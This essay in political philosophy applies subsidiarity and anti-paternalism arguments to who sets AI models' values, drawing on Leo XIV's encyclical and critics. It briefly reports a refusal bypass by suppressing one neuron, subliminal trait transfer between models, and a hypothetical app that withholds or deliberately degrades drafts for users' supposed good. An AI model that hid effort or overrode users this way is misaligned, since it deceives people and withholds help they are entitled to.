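Personalists object to takeovers in nearly the same terms, since they think a town hall that replaces competent parents treats them as mere recipients. But suppose the worn-out parents vote unanimously to hand over the playgroup. The town hall has staff and money to spare, but it refuses because it thinks the parents will stagnate if they stop running things. It is then acting for the parents' good on the assumption that they can't judge it themselves, so the personalist's complaint against the takeover now applies to the refusal.

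The charge does not apply to every use of subsidiarity. If the parents want to keep the playgroup, a town hall that leaves them alone isn't judging them unfavourably. If it refuses their request because other families need the money more, it isn't acting for the parents' benefit. The charge applies most clearly to Finnis's claim that a takeover can be wrongful even when people invite it, because someone then has to tell them that their invitation doesn't count. Pius XI's rule is open to the charge too, since it depends on what people can do, regardless of what they want.

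### Raz and Wall in defence of perfectionism

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz argues that governments exist to help people live well, and that under modern conditions living well means being at least part author of one's life. This requires the mental abilities to understand one's choices, enough worthwhile options, and independence from other people's will. Raz therefore opposes coercing people into good lives but allows the state to subsidise worthwhile activities. For example, a council might pay for a playgroup's hall, but it would not force anyone to run the playgroup.

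Quong thinks Raz's position is inconsistent. Raz opposes manipulation as well as coercion, because both subject one person's will to another's. But Quong argues that a subsidy is manipulative, since the state takes money that people could have spent as they chose and uses it to make one option cheaper. If Raz accepts subsidies for the sake of good choices, Quong doubts that Raz can rule out worse interference. Quong imagines a government that hypnotises its citizens so that they never think of watching bad films. Raz's worry that prison would also block a person's good options does not apply, because this government threatens nobody with prison.

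Billingham has a good reply to the point about subsidies. Quong assumes that the money already belonged, as a matter of justice, to the taxpayers. But on Raz's view, citizens owe one another the conditions of an autonomous life, including a decent range of options, so the tax collects something they owe.

He also makes an argument from public goods, taken partly from Matthew Kramer. Suppose each family moves its child to the town nursery because it opens an hour earlier. The parent-run playgroups close, and a family that would have liked one can no longer find it, although nobody chose foolishly. A council that supports a few parent-run groups to keep the option available isn't judging anyone's choices unfavourably. The cellist could accept this reason without thinking that running a playgroup would make her a fuller person. It would justify keeping some playgroups run by parents, but it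 gives no particular group a claim to be one of them.

Quong further argues that perfectionist rules lack authority even when they would do people good. If a doctor takes charge at the scene of an accident, bystanders should obey her because that is how they can best fulfil their duty to the injured. But an aunt who rightly thinks that her nephew should learn chess gains no authority to make him do it, because he doesn't owe it to anyone. By this reasoning, the council may require a fire exit, which the parents owe to the children, but it may not require the parents to pursue their own growth. Billingham answers that if citizens do owe each other the conditions of autonomy, laws that provide them can have the same authority as the doctor's instructions. This reply helps justify a grant for the hall, but it doesn't give the council the right to refuse a handover that the parents have asked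 for.

Other critics question whether paternalism is such a serious fault. Volberg (2015), in *Implications of Paternalism and Buck-passing*, argues that if paternalism is a wrong that people have a duty to reduce, Quong's definition makes impossible demands on them. Much ordinary kindness would count as paternalism, including the dinner offered to the boyfriend. Chris Mills, whom Billingham discusses, would condemn paternalism only where it disrespects a person's capacity for autonomy, so steps that protect that capacity would be acceptable. Raz's defenders can say the same, but they then rely on the ideal that the cellist and the obedient father reject.

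In *Perfectionism, Reasonableness, and Respect*, Steven Wall replies to Nussbaum that perfectionists shouldn't concede the idea of respect to their opponents, and that they can offer an appealing account of it too. He defines perfectionism as the view that political authority should actively create the conditions in which people can best lead worthwhile lives, which comes close to the positive half of subsidiarity. He argues that respecting persons involves epistemic standards, which concern how well people form their beliefs. A council that agreed with him might say that it respects the cellist by giving her its real reason and listening to her answer, and that hiding the reason because she would dislike it would respect her less. This argument has some force, but the bylaw would still bind her after the discussion.

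### Whether people agree any more about justice

Liberals who exclude ideals of the good life from lawmaking still allow citizens to argue about justice, though people disagree about justice just as bitterly. Half the town may think free playgroup places should go to the poorest families, while the other half thinks every family should pay the same. Why may the council act on one side's view of fairness but not on a view of human flourishing? Quong calls this the asymmetry objection.

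He answers by distinguishing two kinds of disagreement. A disagreement is justificatory if both sides share a standard for assessing it, and foundational if they don't. He defines reasonable people as those who accept that society should be a fair system of cooperation between free and equal citizens, so they share a framework for their disputes about justice. Both sides in the argument about places can appeal to fairness, but an atheist and a devout Catholic who disagree about sex before marriage may have no common starting point.

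This is a real difference, but part of it comes from how Quong defines reasonable people. Billingham points out that a perfectionist could define them as those who also accept certain judgements about the good life. She could then say that her laws are acceptable to all reasonable citizens. Billingham finds nothing in Quong that shows why his definition is better, but doesn't claim that no such argument exists.

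Even critics of perfectionism disagree about who counts as reasonable. Nussbaum wants a more inclusive standard than Rawls's. In *Epistemological Pluralism, Cognitive Liberalism & Authentic Choice*, al-Gharbi (2016) accepts her case against perfectionism but suspects that her version may be more parochial than the one she set out to improve.

Lister (2014), in *Public reason and perfectionism*, suggests a compromise in which public reason permits the state to act on any claims about the good that nobody could reasonably reject. Perhaps everyone could agree that it is bad for a person never to make decisions about her own life. The obedient father might agree, since he decided to join his community and decides each day to stay. But a claim weak enough for him to accept has very little bearing on the playgroup, because he and the other parents make plenty of decisions elsewhere. Most of the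 personalist's case depends on stronger claims about which tasks form people and why.

### Respect for a person's standing to decide

A thinner idea of dignity doesn't require any view about what makes a life go well. Stephen Darwall's *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) treats dignity as each person's authority to make claims on others and hold them to account. Others respect her dignity when they recognise that authority. Respecting the parents in this sense means asking what is theirs to decide, whereas caring for them means asking what would be good for them.

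Jeremy Waldron's *Dignity, Rank, and Rights* (2012) reaches a similar idea through history. Dignity once meant the high rank of nobles and office-holders, and Waldron thinks modern law has extended that rank to everyone. He sees this when the law states a rule and leaves people to apply it to their own conduct, and when courts give them a hearing. The town hall would treat the parents this way if it told them to keep a fire exit clear and left them to arrange the furniture.

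Katzer (2010), in *The Basis of Universal Liberal Principles in Nussbaum's Political Philosophy*, supports this approach from within the liberal debate. He doubts that one can derive liberal principles from an account of human nature or the human good. He thinks the idea of dignity can yield them, but only if it already contains a strong claim that all human beings are equal.

If dignity means having the standing to decide, an unwanted takeover of the playgroup wrongs the parents even when the town hall runs it equally well, because it takes away a decision that was theirs to make. This gives subsidiarity an intrinsic ground that liberals can accept, since it uses the same idea of free and equal persons from which they derive public reason. It also fills a gap in the Catholic argument, which showed that a takeover harms people but had trouble showing that it wrongs them.

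But the parents can waive this claim. If they freely hand the playgroup over, nobody has disrespected their standing, and the respect-based ground gives the town hall no reason to refuse. The same is true if they hand things over a little at a time until they decide almost nothing, though personalists think something has gone wrong in that case. The parents' request may also be an adaptive preference, a want shaped by a lack of opportunities. Terlazzo argues that Nussbaum's own treatment of such preferences is perfectionist, and that it shows people one kind of respect while withholding another. If the town hall overrides the request, it shows too little respect for what the parents say they want, but if it simply accepts the request, it may ignore how they came to want it.

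The idea of standing also doesn't settle whose decision it is. The parents have standing to decide how to run their group, and the townspeople have standing to decide how to spend the town's money. When the playgroup depends on a town grant, both have a good claim. Human-rights law helps a little, because it protects families and associations. The personalist adds that some matters are closer to the core of a person's life than others, but this brings back the contested ideal of the good life.

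### Agreeing on the rule without agreeing on the reason

In 1947 UNESCO asked thinkers from many countries and traditions about the foundations of human rights. Maritain, who introduced the published replies, reported that people with violently opposed philosophies had agreed on a list of rights. Nobody had to give up their philosophy to agree, and Maritain thought practical agreement was the most one could hope for.

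Subsidiarity could probably gain support in the same way. A Catholic, a follower of Mill, a trade unionist and someone who accepts Darwall's account of dignity could all vote for the council's bylaw if it had no preamble. Rawls allows for this. He admits Catholic views of the common good and solidarity into public reason when their holders express them in terms of political values, and he lets citizens argue from their whole philosophy provided they also give public reasons in due course.

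Carozza (2013), in *The Right and the Good, and the Place of Freedom of Religion*, doubts that bare agreement of this sort lasts. He notes that the drafters of the Universal Declaration had already taken a view of the good when they protected the family as the fundamental unit of society but did not include a right to the fruits of one's labour. Judges also need some idea of what the rights are for to decide whether a right to found a family covers artificial reproduction, or where free expression gives way to privacy. Finally, he argues that a culture of respect for dignity needs deeper commitments to survive.

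His strongest point is about application, and the bylaw illustrates it. The voters agree as long as the parents want to keep their playgroup. Once the parents ask the town to take it over, Finnis's followers will say the takeover may still be wrong, while Darwall's will say the parents' request settles the matter. The wording the voters agreed on doesn't show who is right.

Something similar happened this year to Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on artificial intelligence, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026). Humanist Perspectives' *'Magnificent Humanity'*, an article written with the help of an AI model, describes a complete humanist rewriting of the encyclical that keeps its principles and replaces its theology. The article concludes that people can agree about consequences while disagreeing about foundations. But it explains subsidiarity as the principle that decisions belong at the lowest level able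 to make them "effectively", which repeats the lowest-level slogan and which a reader could take for a rule about efficiency. The definition leaves out the intrinsic ground, which was the reason for the Catholic principle, although nobody has argued against it.

### Holding back an answer for the user's good

The same dispute arises over AI. A mother asks an advice app to write to the parents of a child who bit hers. The developer could have trained the model to ask first what she wants to say, and to write a draft only after she has tried one. A personalist can see why, since writing a difficult letter to a neighbour is the kind of act that forms a person. Whether assistants make people dependent is an empirical question, but suppose she would gain from writing the letter herself.

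Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, asks whether an artificial agent should be guided by its user's instructions, intentions, preferences or interests, among other possibilities. An assistant that writes the letter follows the mother's instruction, while one that makes her write it acts on the developer's view of her interests.

Under Quong's test, whether the app is paternalistic depends largely on why it holds back. If it asks whether the families are friends because the answer will improve the letter, it is giving ordinary help. If she told the app that she wanted to practise, the developer is following her own judgement. A service for eight-year-olds can reasonably hold back more, because Quong's presumption doesn't cover young children. An app that won't write a threatening letter protects the other family. But if an adult asks for a letter and gets a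 lesson because the developer thinks people like her don't reflect enough, the developer has treated her paternalistically. It formed that opinion about a large group of users and knows nothing about her.

Secrecy would make matters worse, for example if a developer trained the model to write slightly lifeless drafts in the hope that users would rewrite them. In Billingham's summary of the account Quong uses, someone manipulates a person by deliberately changing her choices to get her to do what she otherwise wouldn't, when she would have preferred the choices she had before. The mother would surely prefer the good draft. Quong adds the condition that the earlier situation was morally acceptable. The developer can reply that it never owed her a good draft, but this is weak if she pays for the app and the developer advertises it as doing its best.

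Those who think paternalism can be justified can defend holding back. Jason Hanna's book on the subject argues that reasons for acting on someone's behalf, or for not acting, can be good even if she doesn't agree with them. An admiring review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews still allowed that some reasonable people might find paternalism distinctively objectionable. On Hanna's view, the mother's growth would count in favour of holding back, but the developer would have to weigh it against her irritation and the chance of having misjudged her. The developer's ignorance of her circumstances counts heavily, since she may have written three such letters already or be typing with a feverish toddler on her lap.

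A developer can give users everything they ask for without respecting them. Billingham points out that a shopkeeper who sets her prices by guessing how customers will behave is not paternalistic, because she does it for her own benefit. A company that makes its assistant as effortless as possible to keep people coming back is in the same position. Quong's objection doesn't apply to such a company, but the personalist's does.

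Much of what the personalist wants doesn't require the app to withhold anything. It can offer to help the mother work out what to say, and write the letter at once if she declines. The public-goods argument also applies, because people who want tools that help them do their own thinking won't find any if nobody builds them. A developer can build such a tool without assuming that people who prefer the finished letter are choosing badly.

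### Whether public reason binds a private company

Rawls would not have required an AI developer to give public reasons. He applies that requirement to judges, officials and candidates for office. He exempts the associations of civil society, which he calls the background culture, and "media of any kind". A Catholic press may publish a parenting guide full of Wojtyła's ideas, and by the same reasoning a Catholic company may train a parenting app on them. Quong's wider version of the requirement still concerns political power, which companies do not ordinarily exercise.

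The exemption makes sense because people can leave. The obedient father can delete an app that keeps praising independence, but he has to obey the bylaw. A developer's binding rule also restricts the model directly and gives the user no orders. But the case for exemption weakens as leaving becomes harder. If the town hall uses an assistant to decide which playgroups get grants, the father can't escape its leanings by choosing another app. The town hall owes him reasons he could accept, and buying a product whose values it never examined doesn't meet that duty. A market with only two or three capable assistants, all with similar leanings, would raise a milder version of the problem.

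Any such extension should cover the rules a developer uses to shape its model, not what people may discuss with it. Rawls wanted full and open discussion in the background culture. An assistant that used only reasons everybody could accept could not help the father write a talk on the beauty of obedience, and so would fail to respect him.

Gabriel, who worked for the AI company DeepMind when he wrote his paper, thinks developers should ask a question much like Rawls's anyway. People hold very different moral beliefs, and he does not want some of them simply to impose their views on the rest, so he looks for fair principles that people could endorse on reflection rather than for the true moral theory. He also warns that the engineering may not be neutral, because reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise a numerical reward, fits utilitarian theories more easily than theories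 built on rights. If he is right, developers have to work to make a model compatible with many outlooks.

The Oxford philosopher Edward Harcourt is sceptical of the search for agreed principles. In *Three cheers for Magnifica Humanitas* (June 2026), he accepts the pope's view that human beings have a special dignity but denies that it needs a theological foundation. He finds this dignity in the ways people already respond to one another, such as giving each other names and treating the dead with solemnity. But he criticises the assumption that making AI ethical means training it to think ethically, on the basis of a consensus. He sees this assumption in both the encyclical's call for an ethical code and Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. He objects that people might agree on something bad or trivial, and that pluralism about how to live might be good in itself. He would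 rather organise the development of AI so that no voice or group of voices drowns out the others.

That would give the father and the cellist a choice of assistants, which neither of them has with bylaws. It wouldn't settle what any single developer should build, since each would still have to decide how its own model answers the mother's request. Harcourt doesn't need the suggestion that pluralism is good in itself, which resembles the doctrines of Berlin and Raz that Nussbaum considers too controversial to govern by. Rawls's more modest observation, that free people will go on disagreeing about how to live, is enough to support a variety of assistants, and the father could accept it while believing that most of the others are wrong.

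## The charge that AI developers take value choices from users and communities

Rawls exempted publishers and other private associations from giving public reasons, and under that exemption an AI company may build whatever values it likes into its model. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV (2026) holds the largest technology companies to a stricter standard. He treats them, rather than the state, as the highest level of the digital world, and so thinks subsidiarity should protect everyone else from them.

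### Companies as the higher body

In paragraph 68, Leo XIV derives subsidiarity from the calling of every man and woman to take ownership of their own lives and to help form society. He argues that institutions must support that responsibility, so higher authorities should not supplant individuals, families, local communities or intermediate bodies. Pius XI had started from the right order of society, and later popes linked his rule to the person, but Leo XIV starts from the person. In paragraph 69 he keeps the principle's positive requirement that the state intervene when people need it, without permanently replacing them. In paragraph 70 he wants people to make decisions as close to home as possible, rather than be "presented with decisions that have already been taken".

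A mother who asks an app about smacking is in that position, because the developer has already influenced which way the reply will lean.

Leo XIV writes in paragraphs 71 and 72 that the companies hold the data and the expertise, and set the terms on which people use services, become visible to others and find economic opportunities. He asks for transparency, independent checks, fair access to data and a way to appeal. He also asks states and international bodies for rules that give schools, associations and religious institutions a voice.

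Those demands would suit a platform that ranks shops or job adverts. Paragraph 104 bears more directly on a model that gives advice. Leo XIV argues there that AI cannot be morally neutral, because every technical tool embodies priorities in what it measures, what it ignores and how it classifies people. He concludes that we must ask what view of the human person went into its design, as well as whether people use it well. In paragraph 107 he applies this to alignment, the work of making AI systems act on human values and intentions. He writes that a more moral AI "is not enough if that morality is determined by a few". People must be able to openly discuss the ethical frameworks behind alignment and hold those frameworks to shared standards of social justice. Otherwise, he argues, the companies' moral vision becomes the "invisible infrastructure" of these systems.

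In that remark, Leo XIV objects even if the developer's judgments about smacking, honesty and saying grace are better than the parents' own, whereas someone who cared only about results would not. The remark doesn't explain why he objects. He might mean that a few people have no right to decide for millions, or that the millions lose something by not deciding for themselves.

Paragraph 109 comes closer to the second reason. There he says that subsidiarity protects communities' ability "to make choices and corrections", rather than leaving them only to oversee standards that others have set. If the town hall wrote the playgroup's behaviour policy and invited the parents to review it every June, the parents could catch its mistakes, but the policy would still be the town hall's.

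The Church teaches morality with authority, so a sceptic may feel that it is badly placed to complain about a few people determining morality. But the Church publishes its teaching under its own name, and on Wojtyła's account a believer has to examine a norm and make it her own conviction. The mother who wanted help with a letter, by contrast, didn't know that she was also getting moral guidance. Leo XIV also wants shared standards of justice to limit the frameworks, so he isn't claiming that morality is whatever a community decides.

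In paragraph 111 he asks developers to embed values seriously, openly and with responsibility towards the communities affected, rather than keep their values out. His biblical model is Nehemiah, who inspected the ruins of Jerusalem, called the families together, gave each a section of wall to rebuild, and coordinated the work. Nehemiah had decided to rebuild the wall before he involved the families.

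### Umbrello's reconstruction

Steven Umbrello, who works at the University of Turin, turns paragraph 107 into an explicit argument. Umbrello (2026), in *Industry Self-Flagging and the Insufficiency Critique of Alignment*, gives three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems cannot avoid encoding a moral vision, because they refuse, recommend, classify and optimise.
2. Whoever controls training and alignment determines what that vision is.
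3. Unless the public deliberates about it politically, a small group's morality becomes the default ethical infrastructure of public life.
4. So alignment is necessary but insufficient, however well its techniques work, because it leaves this lack of deliberation untouched.

The conclusion follows only if we add the premise that it is bad for a small group's morality to become public infrastructure, even when that morality is good. Someone who cares only about how the model behaves could accept the three premises and see no problem. Umbrello says that the Catholic principles of the common good and subsidiarity require public deliberation, but he leaves them out of the formal argument, where they are most needed.

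He also claims that the laboratories have independently reached the same diagnosis, and cites five papers from Apple, Microsoft AI, and Anthropic and its affiliates. A paper is about a different problem from the one he describes if letting the public choose the model's values would not remove the problem it reports, and if an engineering solution to that problem would not remove the complaint about who chose the values.

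By his account, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, and the models' accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain complexity, even when the prompt contained the full solution method. This evidence fails the test on both counts. A model that solved every puzzle could still have values chosen by a few people. Kazemi and colleagues got past seven language models' refusals to help with harmful requests by suppressing a single neuron in each. This is a serious weakness, but a public vote in favour of the refusals wouldn't repair it. Umbrello distinguishes his critique from the claim that alignment fails technically, so evidence of technical failure can hardly confirm it.

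Another of the papers slightly weakens his argument. Cloud and colleagues had a model that preferred owls generate only sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, even when anything to do with owls was filtered out. If traits spread this way, a developer may pass on leanings it never chose, and the premise that whoever controls training determines the moral vision is too strong.

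Bariach and colleagues at Microsoft AI describe risks that may follow when users believe an AI is conscious, including emotional dependence and loss of autonomy. A personalist should worry about both, but these risks arise regardless of the model's values or who chose them.

Favaro and Clark of the Anthropic Institute come closest to supporting the argument. They report that by May 2026 Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, and they endorse the option of a coordinated slowdown if companies could verify one another's compliance. Umbrello infers that decisions about AI are moving into a shrinking circle, with less room to consider alternatives. He may well be right, but the share of code Claude writes doesn't measure who decides what the model should value.

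He concedes that the papers "do not form a unified position", but he reads each as identifying a place where present methods don't fit the task. They show that alignment is insufficient in several ways, but not in the way that concerned Leo XIV.

The companies' accounts of who writes their rules are much better evidence. Amanda Askell wrote most of *Claude's constitution*, which sets out the values Anthropic wants its models to have. Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts, and many other people and several Claude models contributed. Speaking for himself in a talk at Yale Law School, Carlsmith (2026) said that a very small number of people write such documents. He described the process as fairly informal, with an organisation chart and final deciders, as at any private company. He added that the meaning of a word like "ethical" in the document depends in practice on how Claude interprets it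 when helping to produce the training data. Claude therefore also has a part in shaping the values.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) opens with the statement that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. In an opinion piece on the encyclical, Wagman (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said AI leaders, including himself, shouldn't be the ones deciding the technology's future.

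### Secular versions of the charge

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, makes much the same complaint without theology. In AI Frontiers' *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (2025), she objects that a few companies select the training data, set the objectives and decide alone what counts as "aligned". She says they publish general principles but apply them in private, and the people most affected have almost no say. One chart in the article compares GPT's answers to questions about values with those of people in different countries, and the match is worse for countries whose cultures differ more from that of the United States.

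Tang recommends the method Taiwan used in 2024, when online adverts were defrauding people with fake celebrities generated by AI. The government sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers, and 447 citizens who mirrored the population by age, education, region and occupation then deliberated in groups of ten. They looked for proposals that people with different views could still find reasonable. By her account, new laws had unanimous support in parliament within months, and the scam adverts had gone by 2025. Tang served in the government whose policy she describes, so one would want other evidence that the laws got rid of the adverts. The case does show that ordinary people can settle a difficult question quickly. But nearly everybody wants fraud stopped, whereas parents who disagree about smacking want different outcomes.

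She also wants assistants tuned to a community's history, dialect and norms, and trained with rewards for answers that people with opposing views find reasonable. This training works against the aim of fitting the community, because a congregation that wanted an assistant faithful to its own teaching would not be helped by one trained to give answers its opponents find reasonable.

*Infrastructuring Contestability* (2025), a preprint by the independent researcher Andreas Mayer, avoids this difficulty by letting communities differ. It proposes that they write their own value profiles, which are machine-readable statements of priorities, rights and duties. A user could belong to several communities and would decide which profile applies when, for example a "Family-Friendly" profile in a group chat and a "Scientific Discourse" one for the news. The application would adapt its behaviour and flag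 any conflict between profiles. Members who dislike their community's profile could copy and change it, then start a new community. Democratically agreed rules, based on human rights and the law, would set limits on all of this.

The playgroup parents could use such a system. They could write down what they agreed about biting and grace, and the app would draft notices and suggest activities that fit the agreement. A father from a stricter congregation could switch to that congregation's profile when he asked about discipline at home.

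Mayer has not built or tested the system, and he calls it a research programme. He expects problems with communities becoming isolated from one another, rich communities drowning out poor ones, members dominating others within a community, and the effort of managing profiles. That effort is a problem for an argument based on self-realization, because a parent who accepts a profile to avoid spending all evening choosing one has not exercised much judgment.

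### The developers' reply

Developers can answer by starting from Leo XIV's own claim that no AI is neutral. If he is right, somebody has to choose a model's leanings. Suppose a developer tries to make no value choices, and a mother asks the model whether it is wrong to tell her son that Father Christmas exists. The model could decline to answer, which would treat an ordinary question as improper. It could guess what she already thinks and agree with her, which would be flattery. If the developer skipped the training that comes after the model has learned from its initial text, the model would tend to repeat the opinions most common in that text. Each of these is a decision about how to treat her, as is a policy of always presenting several views, so no developer could fulfil a duty to decide nothing.

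This shows that the developer has to make some choices, but not that it must make as many as it does, hide them, or fix them for everybody. The caretaker who opens the church hall has to leave the chairs somewhere, so the parents can't object that he left them in rows, though they could if he had bolted them to the floor. Companies already leave many behaviours as defaults, so the charge has to be about which ones they turn into binding rules.

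Giving people a starting point doesn't always take value choices away from them. Twelve families cannot train a language model, so under the competence condition the task isn't theirs. A company that gives them a model with sensible defaults is providing the help that the positive half of subsidiarity requires from larger bodies. The parents may even benefit from having something to disagree with, as a committee often gets further with a bad draft than with a blank page. Wojtyła accepted that people can make a norm written by others their own if they examine it and are free to reject it.

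This reply is weak because it combines two tasks. The families can't train a model, but they can decide what they want to hear from it about grace or smacking, and a company's skill at training gives it no special claim to make that decision. Also, a starting point helps people think only if they notice it. People can see that a draft policy is a draft, but they may mistake a leaning in a fluent answer for common sense.

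Developers can also justify some limits as protecting people outside the conversation. Subsidiarity protects a group's decisions about its own affairs, but it doesn't entitle the group to help in harming others. Carlsmith, who wants models to be widely adjustable, gives help with biological weapons as an example of something no user should be able to unlock. Few people would feel that this limit made them less of an agent. The harder cases are those where people disagree about what counts as harm. A father who asks how hard he may smack his son thinks he is asking about his own family, but the boy is also a third party. A developer that trains its model to refuse may be right, but it has taken a side in a moral dispute, even if it calls the refusal a safety measure.

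Some fixed rules protect the public from the developer. Carlsmith argues that if companies must publish their models' constitutions, and these forbid models to help anyone, including their maker, abuse power, then outsiders will see when a company removes that rule. He imagines the alarm if Anthropic replaced its long document with an instruction to do whatever the chief executive says. This is a good answer to the worry about invisible infrastructure, though he admits it is incomplete. The text leaves many cases to the model's judgment, and the training data and some of the techniques remain private.

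### Asking outsiders for advice

Companies have also asked for outside voices. Anthropic's co-founder Chris Olah spoke at the Vatican event on 25 May 2026 where Leo XIV presented the encyclical. In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, Olah (2026) admitted that every leading laboratory, including his own, faces commercial and geopolitical pressures, as well as pride and ambition, that can conflict with doing the right thing. He said that the technical workings of a model are a matter for mathematics and programming, but that which character to give it is more clearly a question for religion, philosophy and "society at large". He asked for informed critics who would tell the laboratories when they were failing.

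Some laboratories had already begun to consult outsiders. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave, found that they largely agreed with its published rules, and changed some of the rules where they didn't. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes talks with scholars and clergy from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. After participants in one session discussed how a mentor can act as an outside conscience, Anthropic gave Claude a tool that reminded it of its ethical commitments in the middle of a task, and reports markedly less misaligned behaviour in several internal tests. The discussion evidently gave the engineers a useful idea, but the company hopes only that the talks "might inform" the constitution. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026) covers a meeting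 of Anthropic, OpenAI and religious groups, and reports that advocates of AI regulation were sceptical.

Sceptics can accept that a firm listens carefully and sincerely, and still object that it makes the decisions. Olah wants critics, and good ones would probably improve the models, but this kind of criticism is close to the after-the-fact oversight that Leo XIV considers too small a role for communities. To meet his standard, a company would have to leave some questions for communities to answer.

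The Martens Centre's *Subsidiarity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a Christian-democratic think tank, warns that algorithms now form direct relationships with individuals and so bypass the families, schools and churches where people used to learn to judge. Consulting clergy wouldn't solve this problem. On this view, the playgroup could keep all its formal powers and still lose its work if each parent asked an app about biting at night instead of raising it on Thursday. The parents would share the responsibility. In *Subsidiarity: A New Intellectual Virtue?* (Front Porch Republic, 2026), Andrew Mercer reads Leo XIV as teaching that companies violate subsidiarity when they claim people's intellectual work, and that people violate it when they willingly hand that work over to machines.

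### Whether competition answers the charge

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, thinks the charge is mistaken. Its article *The Vatican's "AI Monopolies" Talk Risks Encouraging Bad Tech Policy* argues that there are hardly any AI monopolies. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek compete with Google, Meta and Alibaba, although the older companies own far more data. The article adds that the Church has traditionally used subsidiarity to limit the state, not private firms, so private arrangements fit the principle better than regulation does. It calls the Pope's interest in international rules especially odd, because they would move decisions to the highest level.

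The point about tradition is weaker than it looks. Pius XI wrote of a "higher association" taking over what lesser ones could do, and Carozza defines a higher group by its scope and authority, so neither account is limited to the state. ITIF also cites Pius XI as broadly praising arrangements that give firms "a certain monopoly privilege". But the phrase comes from his description of Italian fascism, the part of the encyclical that von Nell-Breuning regretted, and it refers to a privilege held by state-recognised syndicates, not firms.

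The point about competition is better. The obedient father can switch assistants, and a small group's morality is less likely to be built into the AI everyone uses if several small groups compete. How much this helps depends on how many real alternatives there are. Carlsmith likes the idea of people switching to an AI they prefer, but he counts only three or four leading companies and doubts that such an expensive industry will ever have many more.

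Even in a crowded market, the parents could only choose among products that others had finished. That choice is worth having, as a choice of nurseries is, but choosing a nursery doesn't replace running a playgroup. Competition could produce a product that users and communities shape for themselves, if enough people wanted one and would pay for it. It could just as well produce a dozen assistants that all smoothly decide everything for the user.

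ITIF is right that regulation meant to return value choices to users and communities can also take those choices away. A law prescribing what every model must say about raising children would take the question from parents as much as a company does, and with more force. Rules that make companies disclose their choices, or give communities a way to change them, are help in the sense of *subsidium*, and paragraph 72 mostly asks for such rules.

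### The democratic complaint and the personalist complaint

Suppose a country holds a referendum on the constitution of its AI models. Schools and churches debate the draft for a year, ten million people vote, and every clause gets a clear majority. Nobody could then say that a few people had determined the models' morality. Umbrello's objection would no longer apply, because it requires only public deliberation.

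A mother who opens the app after the vote still gets answers that others have decided on. She had one vote, and if every voter were equally likely to vote either way, the chance of it breaking a tie would have been about one in 4,000. More importantly, the vote was about a general clause, perhaps that assistants should encourage children's independence, and not about her son. If self-realization requires people to work out for themselves how to live and bring up their children, a referendum can take away their chance to do so as effectively as a company can.

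The democratic complaint is that a few people have no right to decide for everyone what affects everyone, and a fair public procedure answers it. The personalist complaint is that users and communities lose something when they don't decide a question themselves, so even a fair procedure can't answer it if it decides the question for them in advance. Taking part in the debate may also be a form of self-realization, as it perhaps was for the 447 people in Taiwan, but most citizens would have done no more than tick a box.

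Conversely, a democrat can have grounds for complaint where a personalist has much less to object to. A company might have a single owner who answers to no one, and an assistant that lets users decide every question about their own lives and refuses only to help them harm others. A democrat could still ask who gave the owner the right to draw that line.

| Who sets the model's values | Does this answer the democratic complaint? | Does this answer the personalist complaint? |
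|---|---|---|
| A company, for all users | No | No |
| A public vote, for all users | Yes, for those who had a vote | Mostly not |
| A company sets the limits and users choose within them | No | Largely, if users really do choose |
| Communities write profiles, users choose among them, and voters set the limits, as Mayer proposes | Largely | Largely, if members help to write the profiles |

Leo XIV makes both complaints without separating them. His objection to a morality determined by a few sounds democratic. He also makes a personalist argument when he derives subsidiarity from each person's calling to take ownership of her own life. His demand that communities make their own choices and corrections lies between the two, because a community can choose for its members as a majority chooses for a nation. If a parish council picks a value profile and tells every family to use it, the council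 is deciding for the parents instead of the company doing so.

Separating the complaints makes it easier to see which remedy suits which question. Some rules have to be the same for everyone, such as whether an assistant will help write threats or how a town hall may use one to award grants, so the sensible demand is for a public say in them, as Tang wants. Carlsmith agrees that elected governments are the best channel for this, better than focus groups or expert panels, but points out that even a full American debate would leave out most of the people the models affect.

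Other questions don't need a common answer, and voting on them could make matters worse. If a majority passed a law requiring every developer's app to favor independence, the obedient father would have no other app to turn to.

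## The "Social Assistance State" and assistants that do everything

A personalist can object to a takeover without claiming that it makes anyone weaker. After Wojtyła became pope, he did make that claim about welfare states, arguing in the encyclical *Centesimus Annus* (John Paul II, 1991) that a state which does too much for people drains their energy. If he was right, the same may be true of an AI assistant that will write any letter and settle any question of conscience on request. Researchers can test this claim about lost energy, unlike the claim about self-realization.

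### What John Paul II objected to

Most of paragraph 48 sets out what the state should do in the economy. It should guarantee freedom, property, a stable currency and efficient public services, and help businesses to create jobs. He says it can't directly ensure work for everyone without controlling all of economic life. In exceptional cases it may stand in for a part of society that is too weak for its task, as long as it steps back quickly.

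He then turns to the welfare state, which governments expanded to remedy "forms of poverty and deprivation unworthy of the human person". He thinks "excesses and abuses" have since earned it harsh criticism and the nickname "Social Assistance State". He restates Pius XI's principle and argues that when a state ignores it, intervening directly and taking away society's responsibility, this "leads to a loss of human energies and an inordinate increase of public agencies". He says these agencies put procedure ahead of the people they serve, and that spending rises greatly.

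Suppose the town hall sends staff to the playgroup on Mondays because several parents are ill. The parents no longer need to phone around for helpers on Sunday night, so they stop. A year later they don't know who might come if asked, and when the staff are off sick the session doesn't happen. The town hall decides it needs a second team and someone to manage both. John Paul II lists the loss of energy and the growth of agencies side by side, but each could worsen the other.

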